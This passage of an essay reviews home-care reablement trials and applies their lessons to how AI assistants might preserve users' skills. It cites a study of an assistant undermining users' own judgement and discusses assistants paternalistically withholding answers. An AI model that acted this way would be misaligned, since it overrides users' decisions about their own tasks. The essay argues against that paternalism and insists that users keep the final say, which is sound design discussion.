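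Gustafsson and colleagues found no significant difference on the same test, in grip strength or in any of people's ratings of their own abilities. A difference on one question about mobility was no longer significant once they allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested, and their text and table are inconsistent about which group it favoured.

### Wellbeing

The trials give little sign that people feel better for managing on their own, or that they resent having to. Neither Lewin and colleagues nor Tuntland and colleagues found a difference in quality of life. In the Swedish trial, average life satisfaction after six months was 70 out of 100 with reablement and 68 with ordinary care, and people in both groups rated their health at 60.

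King and colleagues found that the restorative group gained 3.8 points more on the SF-36, a widely used questionnaire about health and quality of life. But the confidence interval ran from zero to 7.7, so the true benefit could be almost nothing, and other measures of physical, mental and social wellbeing did not change in either group. In the larger Norwegian study, people who had reablement rated their health 7.6 points higher out of 100 at six months, after adjustment for their starting ratings. By 12 months the difference had shrunk to 2.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. The groups did not differ in pain or anxiety at any point.

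Social life seems especially hard to change. Morgan Parsons and colleagues found no significant gain in social support, although physical performance improved. They suggest that people may not have become fit enough to get about in the community, or may have needed more time to rebuild friendships. In *The evidence on outcomes of rehabilitation and reablement support*, a review from the London School of Economics, Henderson, Byrd and colleagues report that English clients said reablement helped them wash, dress and prepare food again, but did not help them get out of the house or back in touch with others.

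Gustafsson and colleagues read their result more hopefully. Reablement asks more of people than ordinary care does, yet those who received it were just as satisfied with their lives. This bears on the worry that holding back help will make people unhappy. But finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none, and some people may have disliked the demands even if average satisfaction was the same.

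The trials also show little sign of physical harm. Cochrane's *Time-limited home-care reablement services (up to 12 weeks) for supporting older adults* (2016) combined the Australian trial with the smaller Norwegian one and found almost identical death rates with reablement and usual care. In Japan, 10.5 percent of the programme group died or went into hospital, compared with 8.6 percent of the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

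### Cost

Reablement should save money if it reduces spending on care by more than the programme costs. The Australian trial offers the best direct evidence. Over two years, home care and healthcare together cost an average of 19,888 Australian dollars per person in the programme group and 22,757 in the usual care group, a saving of about 13 percent. Cochrane, which reports these figures, rates the evidence as very low quality.

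Reablement need not take many more staff hours than usual care. In the smaller Norwegian trial, people in reablement received an average of 25 hours of home-based services over three months, compared with 20 for people in usual care, a difference that was not significant. But physiotherapists and occupational therapists made 23 percent of the home visits in the reablement group and 3 percent in the usual-care group. Sweden's programme was more intensive and gave each client's two contact workers twice the usual time. Since it did not significantly reduce later care, it may well have cost more overall, although Gustafsson and colleagues did not calculate the costs.

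In the trial reported in the New Zealand thesis, 43 percent of support workers in usual care left their jobs, compared with 18 percent in the restorative service, where job satisfaction also improved. Lower turnover may save money, since replacing staff is expensive, and it spares clients the loss of a familiar helper. However, the restorative workers also got better training and more support from their coordinator, so the restorative approach itself may not be why they stayed.

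An English study compared five councils that offered reablement with five that offered conventional home care. Henderson and colleagues report that social care cost £2,430 per person over a year in the reablement councils and £2,810 in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reablement clients also had a better quality of life, so the researchers put the chance that the service was good value at 98 percent, assuming the public is willing to pay £20,000 for a quality-adjusted life year, the equivalent of one year in full health. When they measured quality of life with a social care questionnaire instead, the chance fell to 68 percent. The councils had chosen their own services, so other differences between them may have affected the results.

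Henderson and colleagues also describe an economic model in which reablement saved £2,061 per person, or about 3.5 percent of the cost of standard care. The model assumes a service like the Australian one, so its result is more an estimate of what such a service might save in England than independent evidence of savings. Nearly all of the projected saving came from social care, which matters in England because councils pay for social care from budgets separate from the health service's.

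### How long the gains last

Few trials have followed people for longer than a year. The smaller Norwegian trial looks encouraging, because the reablement group was still 1.4 points ahead after nine months. Both groups had lost some of their gains by then. Scores fell from 6.9 to 6.3 with reablement and from 5.5 to 4.8 with usual care.

In the larger Norwegian study, the lead halved between ten weeks and a year, partly because the reablement group slipped and partly because the comparison group kept improving. Langeland and colleagues suggest that reablement may help people recover faster without leaving them better off in the long run. Even then, six months of showering alone would be a benefit to someone aged 80. But the researchers stopped collecting data before 268 people had reached the 12-month mark, which left only 52 in the comparison group, so the true lead at a year could be zero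 or as large as it was at ten weeks.

Differences in care use have lasted longer. People in the Australian programme still needed much less personal care after a year. Over two years, they were 13 percent less likely to be approved for a higher level of care, according to Cochrane. This effect is much smaller than the one at three months, but the measures differ, since people can need more help later without having needed any in between.

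The trials in Japan and Sweden followed participants for only three months after the programmes ended, so they provide little evidence of how long any effects last. *Multidisciplinary Allied Health Reablement Model of Care for Older People*, an evaluation of a programme in care homes and the community, reports better physical function after the programme. Staff and participants doubted that the results would last without a plan to maintain them. A client who goes back to a household where others do everything for her has little chance to keep practising.

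### What the reviews conclude

Reviewers who looked at overlapping sets of trials have reached different conclusions. Cochrane, known for its strict reviews of health research, found only two trials that met its criteria, the Australian one and the smaller Norwegian one. Their combined results suggested a small improvement in function, of 0.30 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the reablement group would function better than about 62 percent of people in usual care. But only 249 of the 811 participants contributed to that figure, and the reviewers rated the evidence for every outcome as very low quality. They concluded that the trials could neither support nor refute the effectiveness of reablement.

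Bennett and colleagues were more positive. They included eight trials with 1,777 people and concluded that reablement is effective. The trials used such different measures that the reviewers described the results one by one instead of combining them. The results are weaker than the review's text suggests. It discusses four trials as showing better function, but in three of these the difference between the groups was not significant. In two of the eight trials, both groups received reablement or restorative care, and the researchers were testing something extra, such as more occupational therapy. Those two trials may show how to improve reablement, but not whether it works better than usual care.

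*The components and effects of home rehabilitation on activities of daily living* (Högstedt, Grooten and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent review and has a wider scope. It covers 27 randomised trials of home rehabilitation with 4,948 older people and sorts the programmes into three kinds. Activity-based programmes had people practise or simplify daily tasks and often made changes to their homes. Exercise-based programmes concentrated on strength and balance. In reablement-based programmes, therapists guided home care staff in encouraging clients to do things themselves.

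Across six trials with a total of 1,048 people, activity-based programmes improved basic self-care by 0.29 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.41). Högstedt and colleagues had moderate confidence in this estimate. They found no significant effect on instrumental tasks such as shopping. Exercise-based programmes also seemed to help with self-care, but the evidence was very weak.

The review found no significant effect for reablement. For people's own ratings of their performance, it combined just two trials, the smaller Norwegian one and the Swedish one, with 291 people. For physical performance, it added a Dutch trial of training for home care staff. It did not include the Australian, Japanese and New Zealand trials described above. It excluded services delivered mainly by home help staff, programmes based at a centre, and programmes for people with one particular diagnosis.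 These rules make sense for a review of therapists' work, but home help staff deliver much of what England and New Zealand call reablement or restorative care.

Reablement's combined effect on people's ratings of their own performance was 0.30, apparently also in standard deviations. This is almost the same as the 0.29 for activity-based programmes, but less certain. It came from only two trials, which disagreed with each other, and the confidence interval ran from −0.25 to 0.86, so the true effect could be substantial, zero or even slightly harmful. This uncertainty is not evidence that reablement doesn't work. The two figures also come from different measures, since one is about activities people chose and the other about a standard list of self-care tasks.

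The comparison groups differed too. Three of the six activity-based trials tested versions of the same American programme, and some of these compared it with no treatment or with supervised sitting activities, which are easier to improve on than a home care service. Both kinds of programme also have people practise daily activities and adapt their homes, so their methods overlap. Högstedt and colleagues acknowledge that grouping the trials differently would probably have changed the results.

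### Why the results disagree

Many people recover whichever service they get. They tend to ask for home care at a low point, after a fracture or an illness, and then heal. In the smaller Norwegian trial, usual care clients' ratings rose by 2.7 points, well over half the gain made with reablement. Bennett and colleagues report that 60 percent of the Australian usual care group no longer needed personal care after a year, though this may include some who had died or moved into a care home. Even the interview at the start may help, since naming five difficult activities can prompt people to work on them.

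This is why studies without a comparison group are unreliable. Henderson and colleagues found that most British studies of reablement had none. In one, 62 percent of people left a reablement programme in Northern Ireland with a smaller care package or none, but nobody knows how many would have ended up with less care anyway. Recovery can also make trials produce different results depending on when researchers test people. If most people in a trial would recover by six months anyway, researchers may find a difference at ten weeks but not at six months.

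"Usual care" also varies between trials. In the Swedish trial it could include physiotherapists and occupational therapists, depending on what an assessor thought the person needed, so the trial compared a lot of reablement with care that already contained some rehabilitation. Usual care in the smaller Norwegian trial was mostly practical help, although six of the 30 people had therapy as part of it. If therapists account for reablement's effect, the effect should be larger in Norway than in Sweden, as the trials found.

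Contamination, in which the comparison group gets some of the treatment, could have a similar effect. Lewin and colleagues attribute their null result on function to it, because the whole agency had begun to put more emphasis on independence. This is plausible but doesn't explain the overall pattern very well. In the smaller Norwegian trial, the same staff served both groups, yet people's ratings still differed clearly. The Swedish researchers kept the reablement team separate from ordinary home care and found no effect, though they say some knowledge of the programme may have spread. In Australia, contamination would also have to weaken the effect on function while leaving a very large effect on care use.

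Small samples probably account for more of the disagreement. The smaller Norwegian trial's result is compatible with a true lead of 0.3 to 2.8 points. The Swedish lead of 0.6 falls within that range, though it might be smaller after adjusting for people's starting scores. So the two trials may have measured much the same modest effect, though only one result was statistically significant. Gustafsson and colleagues based their sample size on a pilot study of 25 people that suggested a medium-sized benefit. To have a good chance of detecting a small benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, they would have needed nearly 400 people in each group.

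Finally, the programmes have little in common beyond their aim. Japanese clients went to group sessions, New Zealand's restorative services relied on goal-setting and trained support workers, and the Norwegian and Swedish programmes sent teams into clients' homes. Nearly all combined encouragement with something else, such as exercise, equipment or more time with a therapist. None of these trials tested holding back help on its own. A programme could succeed because of its grab rails or fail because its exercises were too easy, and in either case the result wouldn't show whether doing tasks with clients is better than doing tasks for them.

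### Who benefits most

The trials give services only hints about whom to offer reablement to. Bennett and colleagues, citing the Australian trial, say that people with mild or moderate frailty and people who live alone benefit most. This may be because people with mild frailty have more ability to recover, and people who live alone have nobody to take over the cooking again.

In the larger Norwegian study, by contrast, the people who rated themselves lowest at the start improved most, but this also happened in the comparison group. When people rate themselves on a bad day, their next rating will usually be higher, whatever happens in between. Langeland and colleagues recognise that this effect, known as regression to the mean, may explain their finding. To show that some people benefit more from reablement than others, a study has to find a larger difference between their improvement and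 that of similar people in usual care.

Hattori and colleagues did make that comparison, by age, sex, mild dementia and the number of daily activities people had trouble with, and found no significant differences. But only 28 people in the whole trial stopped using services, so it could have detected only very large differences. The smaller Norwegian trial included many people with fractures, who might have recovered anyway, but it was too small to analyse them separately.

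Motivation may matter more than any diagnosis. Langeland and colleagues report that low motivation was a main reason people did not take part in their study, so its results apply mostly to people who wanted to work on their goals. Both Norwegian studies and the Swedish one also excluded people with more serious cognitive problems. English staff who offer reablement to people with dementia told researchers that it can be useful but takes longer, and that they have to expect less recovery of daily skills.

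## Deciding which abilities to preserve and who chooses

A reablement team has only a few weeks with each client, so it has to choose which activities to work on and which to leave to carers. The client makes much of that choice, at least in principle. Branderhorst-Pruijssers, Metzelthin and colleagues (2026), in *Positive changes after a reablement program for older people in the Netherlands*, describe how five Dutch home care organisations made the choice in the Longer Active at Home programme.

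### How a reablement team sets goals

When someone asks for home nursing, a district nurse explains the programme by phone. The nurse and an occupational therapist then visit together and ask what the person thinks is important to be able to do again. They use the COPM interview to narrow the answer to at most five activities, and the person's first ratings of these become the baseline.

Staff then watch how much the client can do at home. They discuss with the client how to reach each goal and write instructions for everyone who visits, so that one nursing assistant doesn't do up buttons that another has left to the client. After 12 weeks, or sooner if the client has reached the goals, they rate the same activities again and the district nurse decides what care should continue.

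This last step determines which tasks the carer keeps doing. Clients in the study received an average of 169 minutes of nursing a week at the start and 40 at the end. The study had no comparison group, so many of them might have needed less help by then anyway. Nursing could stop altogether for some clients, but others still needed it at the end.

The 72 clients set 231 goals. About 41 percent concerned personal care, 29 percent moving around, 19 percent running the household and 7 percent leisure. Two thirds of the clients already had domestic help when they started, so some may have been happy to leave the cleaning to someone else. The goals people name probably also depend on who is asking. Someone who has asked for a nurse to help them wash will tend to talk about washing, and users of a coding assistant would probably talk about programming if it asked which skills they wanted to keep.

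Clients had less say over whether to have goals. One district nurse told the researchers that the team starts everyone on the programme. The study excluded anyone who did not name a goal, so it can't show what happened to people who only wanted the help. Some clients found it hard to rate their abilities with a number, and in about half of cases the staff were too busy to assess the client together.

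### What clients mean by independence

Branderhorst-Pruijssers and colleagues interviewed ten clients after the programme. One now needed more time for tasks but had the time and was content. This client had also liked having a helper in the room, "even if they just stand there". The occupational therapists recruited all ten clients at the final evaluation, so the sample excluded anyone who had refused the programme or dropped out.

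Staff met more resistance than these interviews suggest, especially from clients who already had care and from relatives who expected more care. One nursing assistant often heard such clients say that they had worked hard all their lives and were entitled to help. Their argument is about what they are owed, so showing them that they can manage alone does not answer it.

Bölenius, Lämås and Edvardsson (2023), in *Older adults' experiences of self-determination when needing homecare services*, interviewed 15 people in northern Sweden who had ordinary home care. Their municipality had recently taught staff to involve clients more in decisions. When an experienced helper knew how they liked things done and they didn't have to explain, some clients felt independent even though staff did much of the work.

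Other clients did not want to decide everything themselves. They felt safer when someone supported them in their decisions, and some were relieved to accept that they depended on others. One client had found dependence hard at first but had got used to it over five or six years. It is hard to tell from an interview whether the client was content or had stopped hoping for anything else.

When clients felt powerless, it was often because nobody listened to them. Staff refused small requests because the task was not on their list, and after several refusals clients stopped asking. One client wanted help with the food, but the staff member said his job was only to put it in the microwave. The client told him that in that case no help was needed. Someone who counted only the tasks clients do without help would record this as a gain in independence.

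With AI too, people can hand over a task but keep the decisions about it, or do the task but hand over the decisions. Someone can let an assistant write a letter and still decide what it should say and whether to send it, while a programmer can type every line by hand and still accept every design choice an assistant suggests. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, to find out how often it undermined users' own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions, and reports that the potential for this appears to be increasing. Designing an assistant only to keep people in practice at tasks could leave this problem unaddressed.

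### Five questions about an ability

The home care interview works partly because almost everyone needs to wash, dress and eat, and clients can name the activities that have become hard. People bring thousands of different tasks to an AI assistant, including many that they never learned to do and have no reason to learn. A designer needs some way to sort them, and could ask five questions about any ability:

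1. Does the user want it?
2. Will the user need it when the assistant fails or is absent?
3. Will the user need it to check the assistant's work?
4. Does it decay without use?
5. What does practice cost?

It can be hard to tell what users want from what they ask for. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) distinguishes a person's considered values, which reflect the life they want to lead, from passing preferences that may conflict with those values. Acting on a passing preference can matter for bigger choices, though not for trivial ones such as which pencil to sign a form with.

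They turn this into a formal test. Let Q be the set of lives open to a person before they use an AI system, and Q′ the set open to them afterwards. Let v(b) stand for how well a life b fits the person's considered values. It can have several parts, such as family and work, which need not reduce to a single number. Take the best lives in Q, meaning those that no other life in Q beats. Using the system is morally permissible only if, for each of these lives b, Q′ contains a life b′ such that

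v(b′) is at least as good as v(b).

To count as assistance with the person's life plans, the system must also make at least one of these lives strictly better. A smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for their phone will usually fail this test, though it offers what London and Heidari call a weak benefit.

Suppose a student who wants to be an engineer lets an assistant do all the algebra homework. If the student then can't get through an engineering degree, the best life in Q is no longer available, and Q′ may contain nothing as good. If so, the assistant fails the test, even if the student was pleased with its help. But the test assumes that v stays fixed, and using an assistant may change what people value. Someone who stops writing for five years may no longer care about writing. London and Heidari leave such changes for later work.

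The second and third questions are about risk. An assistant may be unavailable because of an outage, a price rise or an exam, and it may also make mistakes. Checking its work often takes less skill than doing the work, since a person can see that a total is far too high without being able to work it out. But sometimes checking takes the same skill that people lose the chance to practise when they use an assistant. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who used AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors, a skill they would need to check an assistant's code.

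Nobody knows the answer to the fourth question for most of the skills that people now hand to assistants. The colonoscopy studies disagree even about one well-defined skill in experienced doctors. The question applies only to users who already have the ability.

Practice takes time, can be frustrating, and can make the result worse, sometimes for other people. If the answers to the first three questions are all no, the designer can leave the task to the assistant. If any of them is yes, the designer can use the fourth to estimate how soon the person needs practice, and the fifth to judge whether a less demanding protection, such as a backup, would be enough. The questions don't produce a score, and two sensible designers could disagree about the answers.

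### Four users

The table gives rough answers for four invented users. The last is a blind person who uses an assistant to describe images and screens.

| | Student learning algebra | Doctor reading scans | Person who hates tax forms | Blind user of an access tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the ability? | Probably, but not tonight | Usually | No | Sight is not on offer |
| Needs it without the assistant? | Yes, in exams | Yes, if the system is down | Rarely | Needs a backup instead |
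| Needs it for checking? | Yes | Yes | A little | Needs another way to check |
| Decays without use? | Has not formed yet | Unclear | Yes, and the rules change | Does not apply |
| Cost of practice | Time and frustration | Time, and perhaps missed disease | A weekend a year | Loss of access, with no gain |

The case for protecting an ability is clearest for students. In the Chinese school records, students who let AI do their homework got better homework marks and worse exam marks, which most of them would not have chosen. Parents and teachers also have a say. They normally decide that children will learn algebra even if the children don't want to, and few people object. The case is weaker after school. An adult who has passed the exam and never needs to solve a quadratic equation again can reasonably forget how.

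The doctor's preferences matter less, because patients bear the risk. A doctor who would rather let the software find every tumour still has to notice when it misses one, as long as hospitals rely on doctors to catch its errors. The hospital therefore has good reason to insist on practice, but it has to choose the practice carefully. If the software helps to find disease, switching it off for every tenth patient would maintain doctors' skills but make it more likely that disease is missed in those patients. Practising on old scans with known diagnoses would take up the doctor's time but put nobody at risk.

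For the person who hates tax forms, staying able to fill them in alone isn't worth the effort. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the assistant fails just before the deadline once in 20 years, and that an accountant would then charge £300. As insurance, the skill is worth about £15 a year, but keeping it up takes a weekend every year. This person only needs to know roughly what they earned and be able to read a short summary, so that they notice if the assistant has left out a second job.

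If designers treat all reliance as a weakness, an assistant might make the blind user try harder before it describes a picture, which would be like taking away Gianni's grab rails to improve his balance. *Channelling, Coordinating, Collaborating* (Xiao and Holloway, 2026) argues that many disabled people get complex things done by working with others, and that designers should support this interdependence instead of thinking only about what one person can do alone. Blind runners, for example, coordinate with sighted guides through their voices and movements.

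On this view, access can increase a person's control. In a design team, a blind member with independent access to the shared screen no longer has to ask what they missed and can tell the team which decision to revisit. Xiao and Holloway want AI contributions to remain proposals that people can change, and systems to show what the AI is uncertain about. Showing uncertainty would help with the third question, since a blind user can't check a description by looking. Their framework is conceptual, and they say it still needs testing with disabled people.

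A designer who puts a disabled user in the last column still needs to ask which abilities that person wants to build. They may want to learn Spanish or programming, and an assistant that did all the exercises for them would fail them as it would anyone else. The same task can include both access and practice. For example, an assistant can read out a whole maths problem and leave the solving to the user.

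### Is it paternalistic to protect an ability?

An adult who asks for a spreadsheet formula has usually decided how to spend their time. An assistant that replies with a lesson overrides that decision for the user's supposed good. People would soon stop asking a friend who did this every time. A company that built this behavior into an assistant would impose it on millions of strangers, some of whom can already write the formula and are just busy.

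Disabled people have particular reason to worry about paternalism. Xiao and Holloway note that disability scholars often criticise assistive technology for it, and warn that advanced AI could repeat it in new words. Reablement is open to the same criticism, especially when the authority encouraging a client to manage alone saves money if the client does.

The best reply is that a designer can't avoid influencing the user. Making an assistant always give the full answer is also a choice, and users who lose a skill because of it may never have agreed to that. Many people who want a spreadsheet formula today would also like to understand spreadsheets, but they can't weigh the two options if the assistant only offers the formula. Asking once whether someone wants the answer or an explanation takes a few seconds and lets them choose.

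This reply justifies asking and offering, but not withholding the answer from an adult who still wants it. Appeals to considered values are also easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to overrule a person can claim to know what that person really values. London and Heidari discuss someone who works long hours because they find the job fulfilling. Even if rest would be good for them, respect for their life plan counts against forcing them to take time off. Similarly, it counts against designers forcing people to write their own emails, even if the designers believe they should.

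The objection is weaker when the user is a child or when the ability protects someone else. A hospital that makes its doctors practise on old scans does so to protect patients, so it doesn't have to claim that practice is good for the doctors. For most adults doing their own tasks, though, the objection holds, and the user should have the final say.

### If a capable assistant is always available

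Many adults have forgotten how to do long division by hand, and it has done them no harm. If a capable assistant is always available, people never have to perform a task without one, and time spent maintaining the ability to do so is wasted. Assistants are also improving, so a skill that someone works to keep today may be even less useful in five years.

London and Heidari's test partly supports this objection. It considers which lives a person can lead, so losing an ability does no harm if an assistant keeps all the same lives open. But some people value the activity itself. In one of their examples, camping and fishing are an essential part of a good life for one person, while another sees them as just one way to connect with nature and could switch to something else without losing much. Similarly, someone who loves writing letters loses something when an assistant writes them, even if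 the assistant never breaks down.

For everyone else, the best reply is that a person who has an assistant available may still be unable to judge its work. A second assistant can fill in during an outage and check the first one's answers, but two systems with similar training may make the same mistake. The user also has to know enough to ask for the right thing. Someone who has never learned what a mortgage is may ask the wrong question and get a correct answer that doesn't help them.

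This reply also becomes weaker as assistants improve. If an assistant is almost always right, a user who checks its work will seldom find a mistake, and may mistakenly change something that was right. There is then little reason to preserve people's ability to redo the whole task, though they would still need to be able to say what they want and notice when they haven't got it.

Society may need more unaided skill than any one user does. A hospital could manage with a few doctors who stay in practice without AI, so that somebody can take over or investigate when the software goes wrong. But each doctor might prefer that a colleague do it. An assistant that considers only its current user's needs would reasonably tell each of them that they don't have to practise, and the hospital could end up with no doctors who can work without AI.

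### Where the comparison with home care breaks down

Availability is one of the main differences between an AI assistant and a carer. A client who can't shower alone has to wait for the morning visit, so regaining the ability gives them back control of their day. Someone who can't write a spreadsheet formula can get one from an assistant in a few seconds. Home care is also scarce. When a client needs less of it, nurses have more time for other people, whereas writing a formula for one user barely reduces the help available to others.

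Reablement clients are mostly trying to recover basic abilities that they had until recently. They have several reasons to wash and dress themselves, including exercise and privacy, but few of these reasons apply to filling in a tax form. Home care also adds little to the argument for learning algebra, which comes from schools, or to the argument for doctors to keep practising their skills, which comes from patient safety.

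The interview doesn't transfer easily to AI assistants either. A nurse and a therapist can spend an hour in someone's home and come back over 12 weeks. An assistant often has only a single request from a person, and a user who wants a formula would not put up with discussing their life goals first. A designer could ask users a few questions at sign-up and let them change their answers later, but people may not know in advance which skills they will miss.

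### What developers say they want

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to consider what users are asking for, their deeper goals and unstated standards, their right to make decisions about their own lives, and their long-term flourishing. It accepts a user's reliance on Claude if it is the kind that the user "would endorse on reflection". For example, a person who requests some code may not want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if the person has said that they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest.

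This fits the person who hates tax forms, who would endorse relying on an assistant however long they thought about it. It is harder to apply to the doctor, because whether relying on the software is wise depends partly on whether unaided skill declines. The doctor can't find that out by reflecting, and the assistant doesn't have the answer either.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, updated its guidelines, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the new version on five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". This definition covers both deciding and doing. It sounds more ambitious than Anthropic's test, since a person might endorse relying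 on an assistant without becoming any more able.

OpenAI also limits how far its models should go in pursuing what they take to be a user's real interests. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, and help them think it over, but it should not act as if they have already made the decision it predicts they might eventually make.

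Under Anthropic's test, Claude estimates what the user would endorse, while the OpenAI passage focuses more on who makes the final decision. Claude might give the spreadsheet user the formula because most people in that position would be happy never to learn it. A model following the OpenAI passage might mention that the user has asked for the same formula every week, offer to explain it, and then do whatever the user chooses. In practice the results could be similar, because Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid paternalism and respect users' choices. Both assistants also have to guess what the user wants when asking would be a nuisance.

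Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy, since most people would be glad of the warning. The student who wants the last answer at midnight is a harder case. OpenAI has said that its models should neither condescend to teenagers nor treat them as adults, which rules out the extremes but doesn't settle whether to give the student the answer. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be over 18, but lets other companies build products on Claude and restrict its default behavior. A tutoring company could use this to have Claude give hints instead of solutions, and the company rather than the student would then be making the choice.

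Both companies acknowledge that their assistants don't fully follow these documents. Askell and colleagues write that training is difficult and that Claude might not always match the constitution's ideals. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, OpenAI said that its models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods to change this.

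## Giving the least help that works, then stepping back

Once a client has chosen a goal, such as washing alone, staff have to help them reach it without taking over or leaving them stuck. Occupational therapists usually start by dividing the task into steps, which they call task analysis. They watch the client try the task, note which steps go wrong, and see whether changing the task or the room would make those steps easier. If the client still needs help, they offer the mildest kind that works. The client practises, and staff reduce the help as the client manages more, which therapists call fading. After some weeks, they review what help the client still needs.

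None of the reablement trials tested this routine on its own.

### Washing, one step at a time

Leverton, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting independence at home for people living with dementia*, spent 100 hours watching 16 English home care workers with 17 clients. This was ordinary home care, not reablement. One client, called Beth in the paper, was 85 and received all her care in bed. On one visit, a worker called Amy told Beth that they were going to wash her face, and began. Beth asked what she was doing, and Amy explained again. Beth said she was used to washing and dressing herself, and started to cry.

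Another worker, Alice, told Beth that they were going to wash her hands, then asked whether she would like to try washing herself. Beth washed most of her upper body with a flannel. Alice told her each step as it came, such as which hand to use or which arm to wash under, and touched the hand or arm she meant.

Beth could evidently do more than Amy's visit suggested. But these are field notes from two moments, and Beth may have been more alert during one of them. Leverton and colleagues also did not measure whether washing herself helped Beth keep the ability.

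Washing the upper body means wetting and wringing out the flannel, washing the face, then each arm and underarm, and drying. People get stuck on these steps for different reasons. Someone with a weak grip can't wring out the flannel, and someone with a stiff shoulder can't reach the far armpit. Someone with dementia may have the strength and the reach but lose track of what comes next. That seems to have been Beth's difficulty, since Alice did little more than tell her the order of the steps. Those instructions wouldn't have helped someone with a stiff shoulder, who might have managed with a long-handled sponge.

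Staff therefore need to know why a step fails before they decide how much to help with it. Lee, Park and Chang (2021), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Function-Focused Care Education for Nursing Home Practitioners*, interviewed 30 staff in Korean nursing homes about a similar approach to care. One nurse explained that a resident whose arm grows weaker as a stroke progresses may describe the weakness as pain. Another wanted to learn from social workers how to tell whether a resident who won't move is tired or depressed. Encouraging either resident to try harder would not address the cause, and in the first case might delay urgent treatment.

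Changing the task or the room can remove the need for help. A person with dementia told Leverton's team that someone who can no longer tie laces should get slip-on shoes. For washing, the change might be a chair by the basin or a lighter flannel. But changes to a home can also make it feel unfamiliar. One client, Brian, had recently moved with his wife to a home with an accessible wet room. He found the wet room claustrophobic, and his wife and the care worker often had trouble getting him to go in.

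For the steps that remain difficult, a worker can think of help as a ladder:

1. **Wait.** The client holds the flannel, and the worker says nothing for several seconds.
2. **Give a spoken cue.** "Now the other arm."
3. **Demonstrate.** The worker mimes washing under her own arm.
4. **Guide.** The worker puts a hand under the client's elbow to start the movement.
5. **Do the step.** The worker washes under the arm, then hands the flannel back.

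The worker gives stronger help only when milder help has failed, and waits again at the start of the next step. A client who needs someone else to wash her back may still be able to dry her own face.

Even a cue can be more help than a client needs. Leverton's team watched a worker, Anya, with a client, Belinda, who was eating her cereal slowly. Anya kept telling her to eat it, then took the spoon out of her hand and stirred the bowl. Belinda was already managing and needed no help.

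Starting with the least help means the client may fail several times before the help is strong enough. With people who have memory problems, some therapists instead give enough help for the person to get the step right the first time, so that they don't rehearse mistakes, and then gradually withdraw the help. Alice's approach was closer to this, since she seems to have given each instruction as the step came up instead of waiting for Beth to get stuck.

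Staff can only gradually reduce their help if they know how much the last worker gave. If Alice notes that Beth washed her left arm after one cue, the next worker, Amy, can try waiting before she gives that cue. Without the note, how much help Beth gets depends on which of them comes.

### When to do the task for someone

Pain is a reason to stop. If lifting an arm hurts, the worker should wash under it and tell a nurse or therapist, who can find out why and decide whether practice is safe. Lee and colleagues include managing discomfort among the skills for this kind of care, along with motivating and coaching.

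Danger can also justify taking over at once, without trying a spoken cue first, as when a client sways on a wet floor. But preventing every risk also does harm. After social services decided that Beatrice, who was 96, should stay in bed, a worker feared that after a week she would no longer have the strength to hold herself up or walk. Another worker told Leverton's team that clients will always have falls, because people who never fall aren't moving around. It is usually better to take over the dangerous step and leave the rest to the client.

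Exhaustion is harder to judge, because the client can do the task. Suppose a woman can wash and dress alone, but it takes her an hour and she then sleeps until the afternoon. If she most wants to have lunch with her sister, the worker should wash her so that she can save her energy.

Finally, some decline will not respond to practice. If a client has a progressive illness such as dementia, asking them to keep trying a step they have lost can mean they fail at it every morning. Staff can let the client keep doing the steps they still can, and take over more as the illness advances. But staff may mistake a temporary loss for a permanent one. Someone weak from an infection can look as though they will never wash alone again, and needs another chance after recovering.

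### Ending the service

If gradually withdrawing help has worked, staff mostly watch during the last visits of a reablement service. After the final rating of the client's goals, any care that continues should cover only the steps the client still can't do alone.

Besides equipment, the service should leave long-term carers knowing what the client does alone and which cue works at which step, and it should give the client someone to call if things get worse. A call or visit a month or two after the service ends could reveal, for example, that a daughter has started doing all the washing again.

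Leverton and colleagues describe a much worse ending in ordinary home care. A worker called Angela had looked after her client Betty for more than two years and had taken on extra responsibilities because relatives asked her to. The family then dismissed her for becoming too involved, and she could not go back even to say goodbye. Unless Angela had written down how much Betty could do when reminded, the next worker would not have known.

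### The same steps for an assistant

The table translates the routine for an assistant whose user wants to get better at spreadsheets.

| Step | Washing | Writing a spreadsheet formula |
|---|---|---|
| Break the task down | Wet the flannel, wash each part, dry | Decide what to calculate, choose the operation, refer to the right cells, check the result |
| Find the step that fails | Watch the client try | Ask for the user's attempt, or read the formula in the cell |
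| Change the task or the room | Put a chair by the basin | Rearrange the data so that a simpler formula works |
| Give the mildest help that works | Wait, cue, demonstrate, guide, do | Let the user try, ask a question, show a similar example, give part of the formula, give all of it |
| Practise | Wash every morning | Leave the next similar formula to the user |
| Fade | Try a milder cue than last time | Start with less help than last time |
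| Review | Rate the activity again and decide what care continues | Ask whether the user still wants to do this alone |

An assistant that sees only a typed question can't watch the user try, so it has to ask for an attempt or guess where the problem is. An assistant that works inside a spreadsheet can read the broken formula. To gradually withdraw its help, an assistant also has to remember earlier conversations. Otherwise it would give a user the same help in December as in January. But that memory leaves the developer with a record of what each user can't do, which some users would not want.

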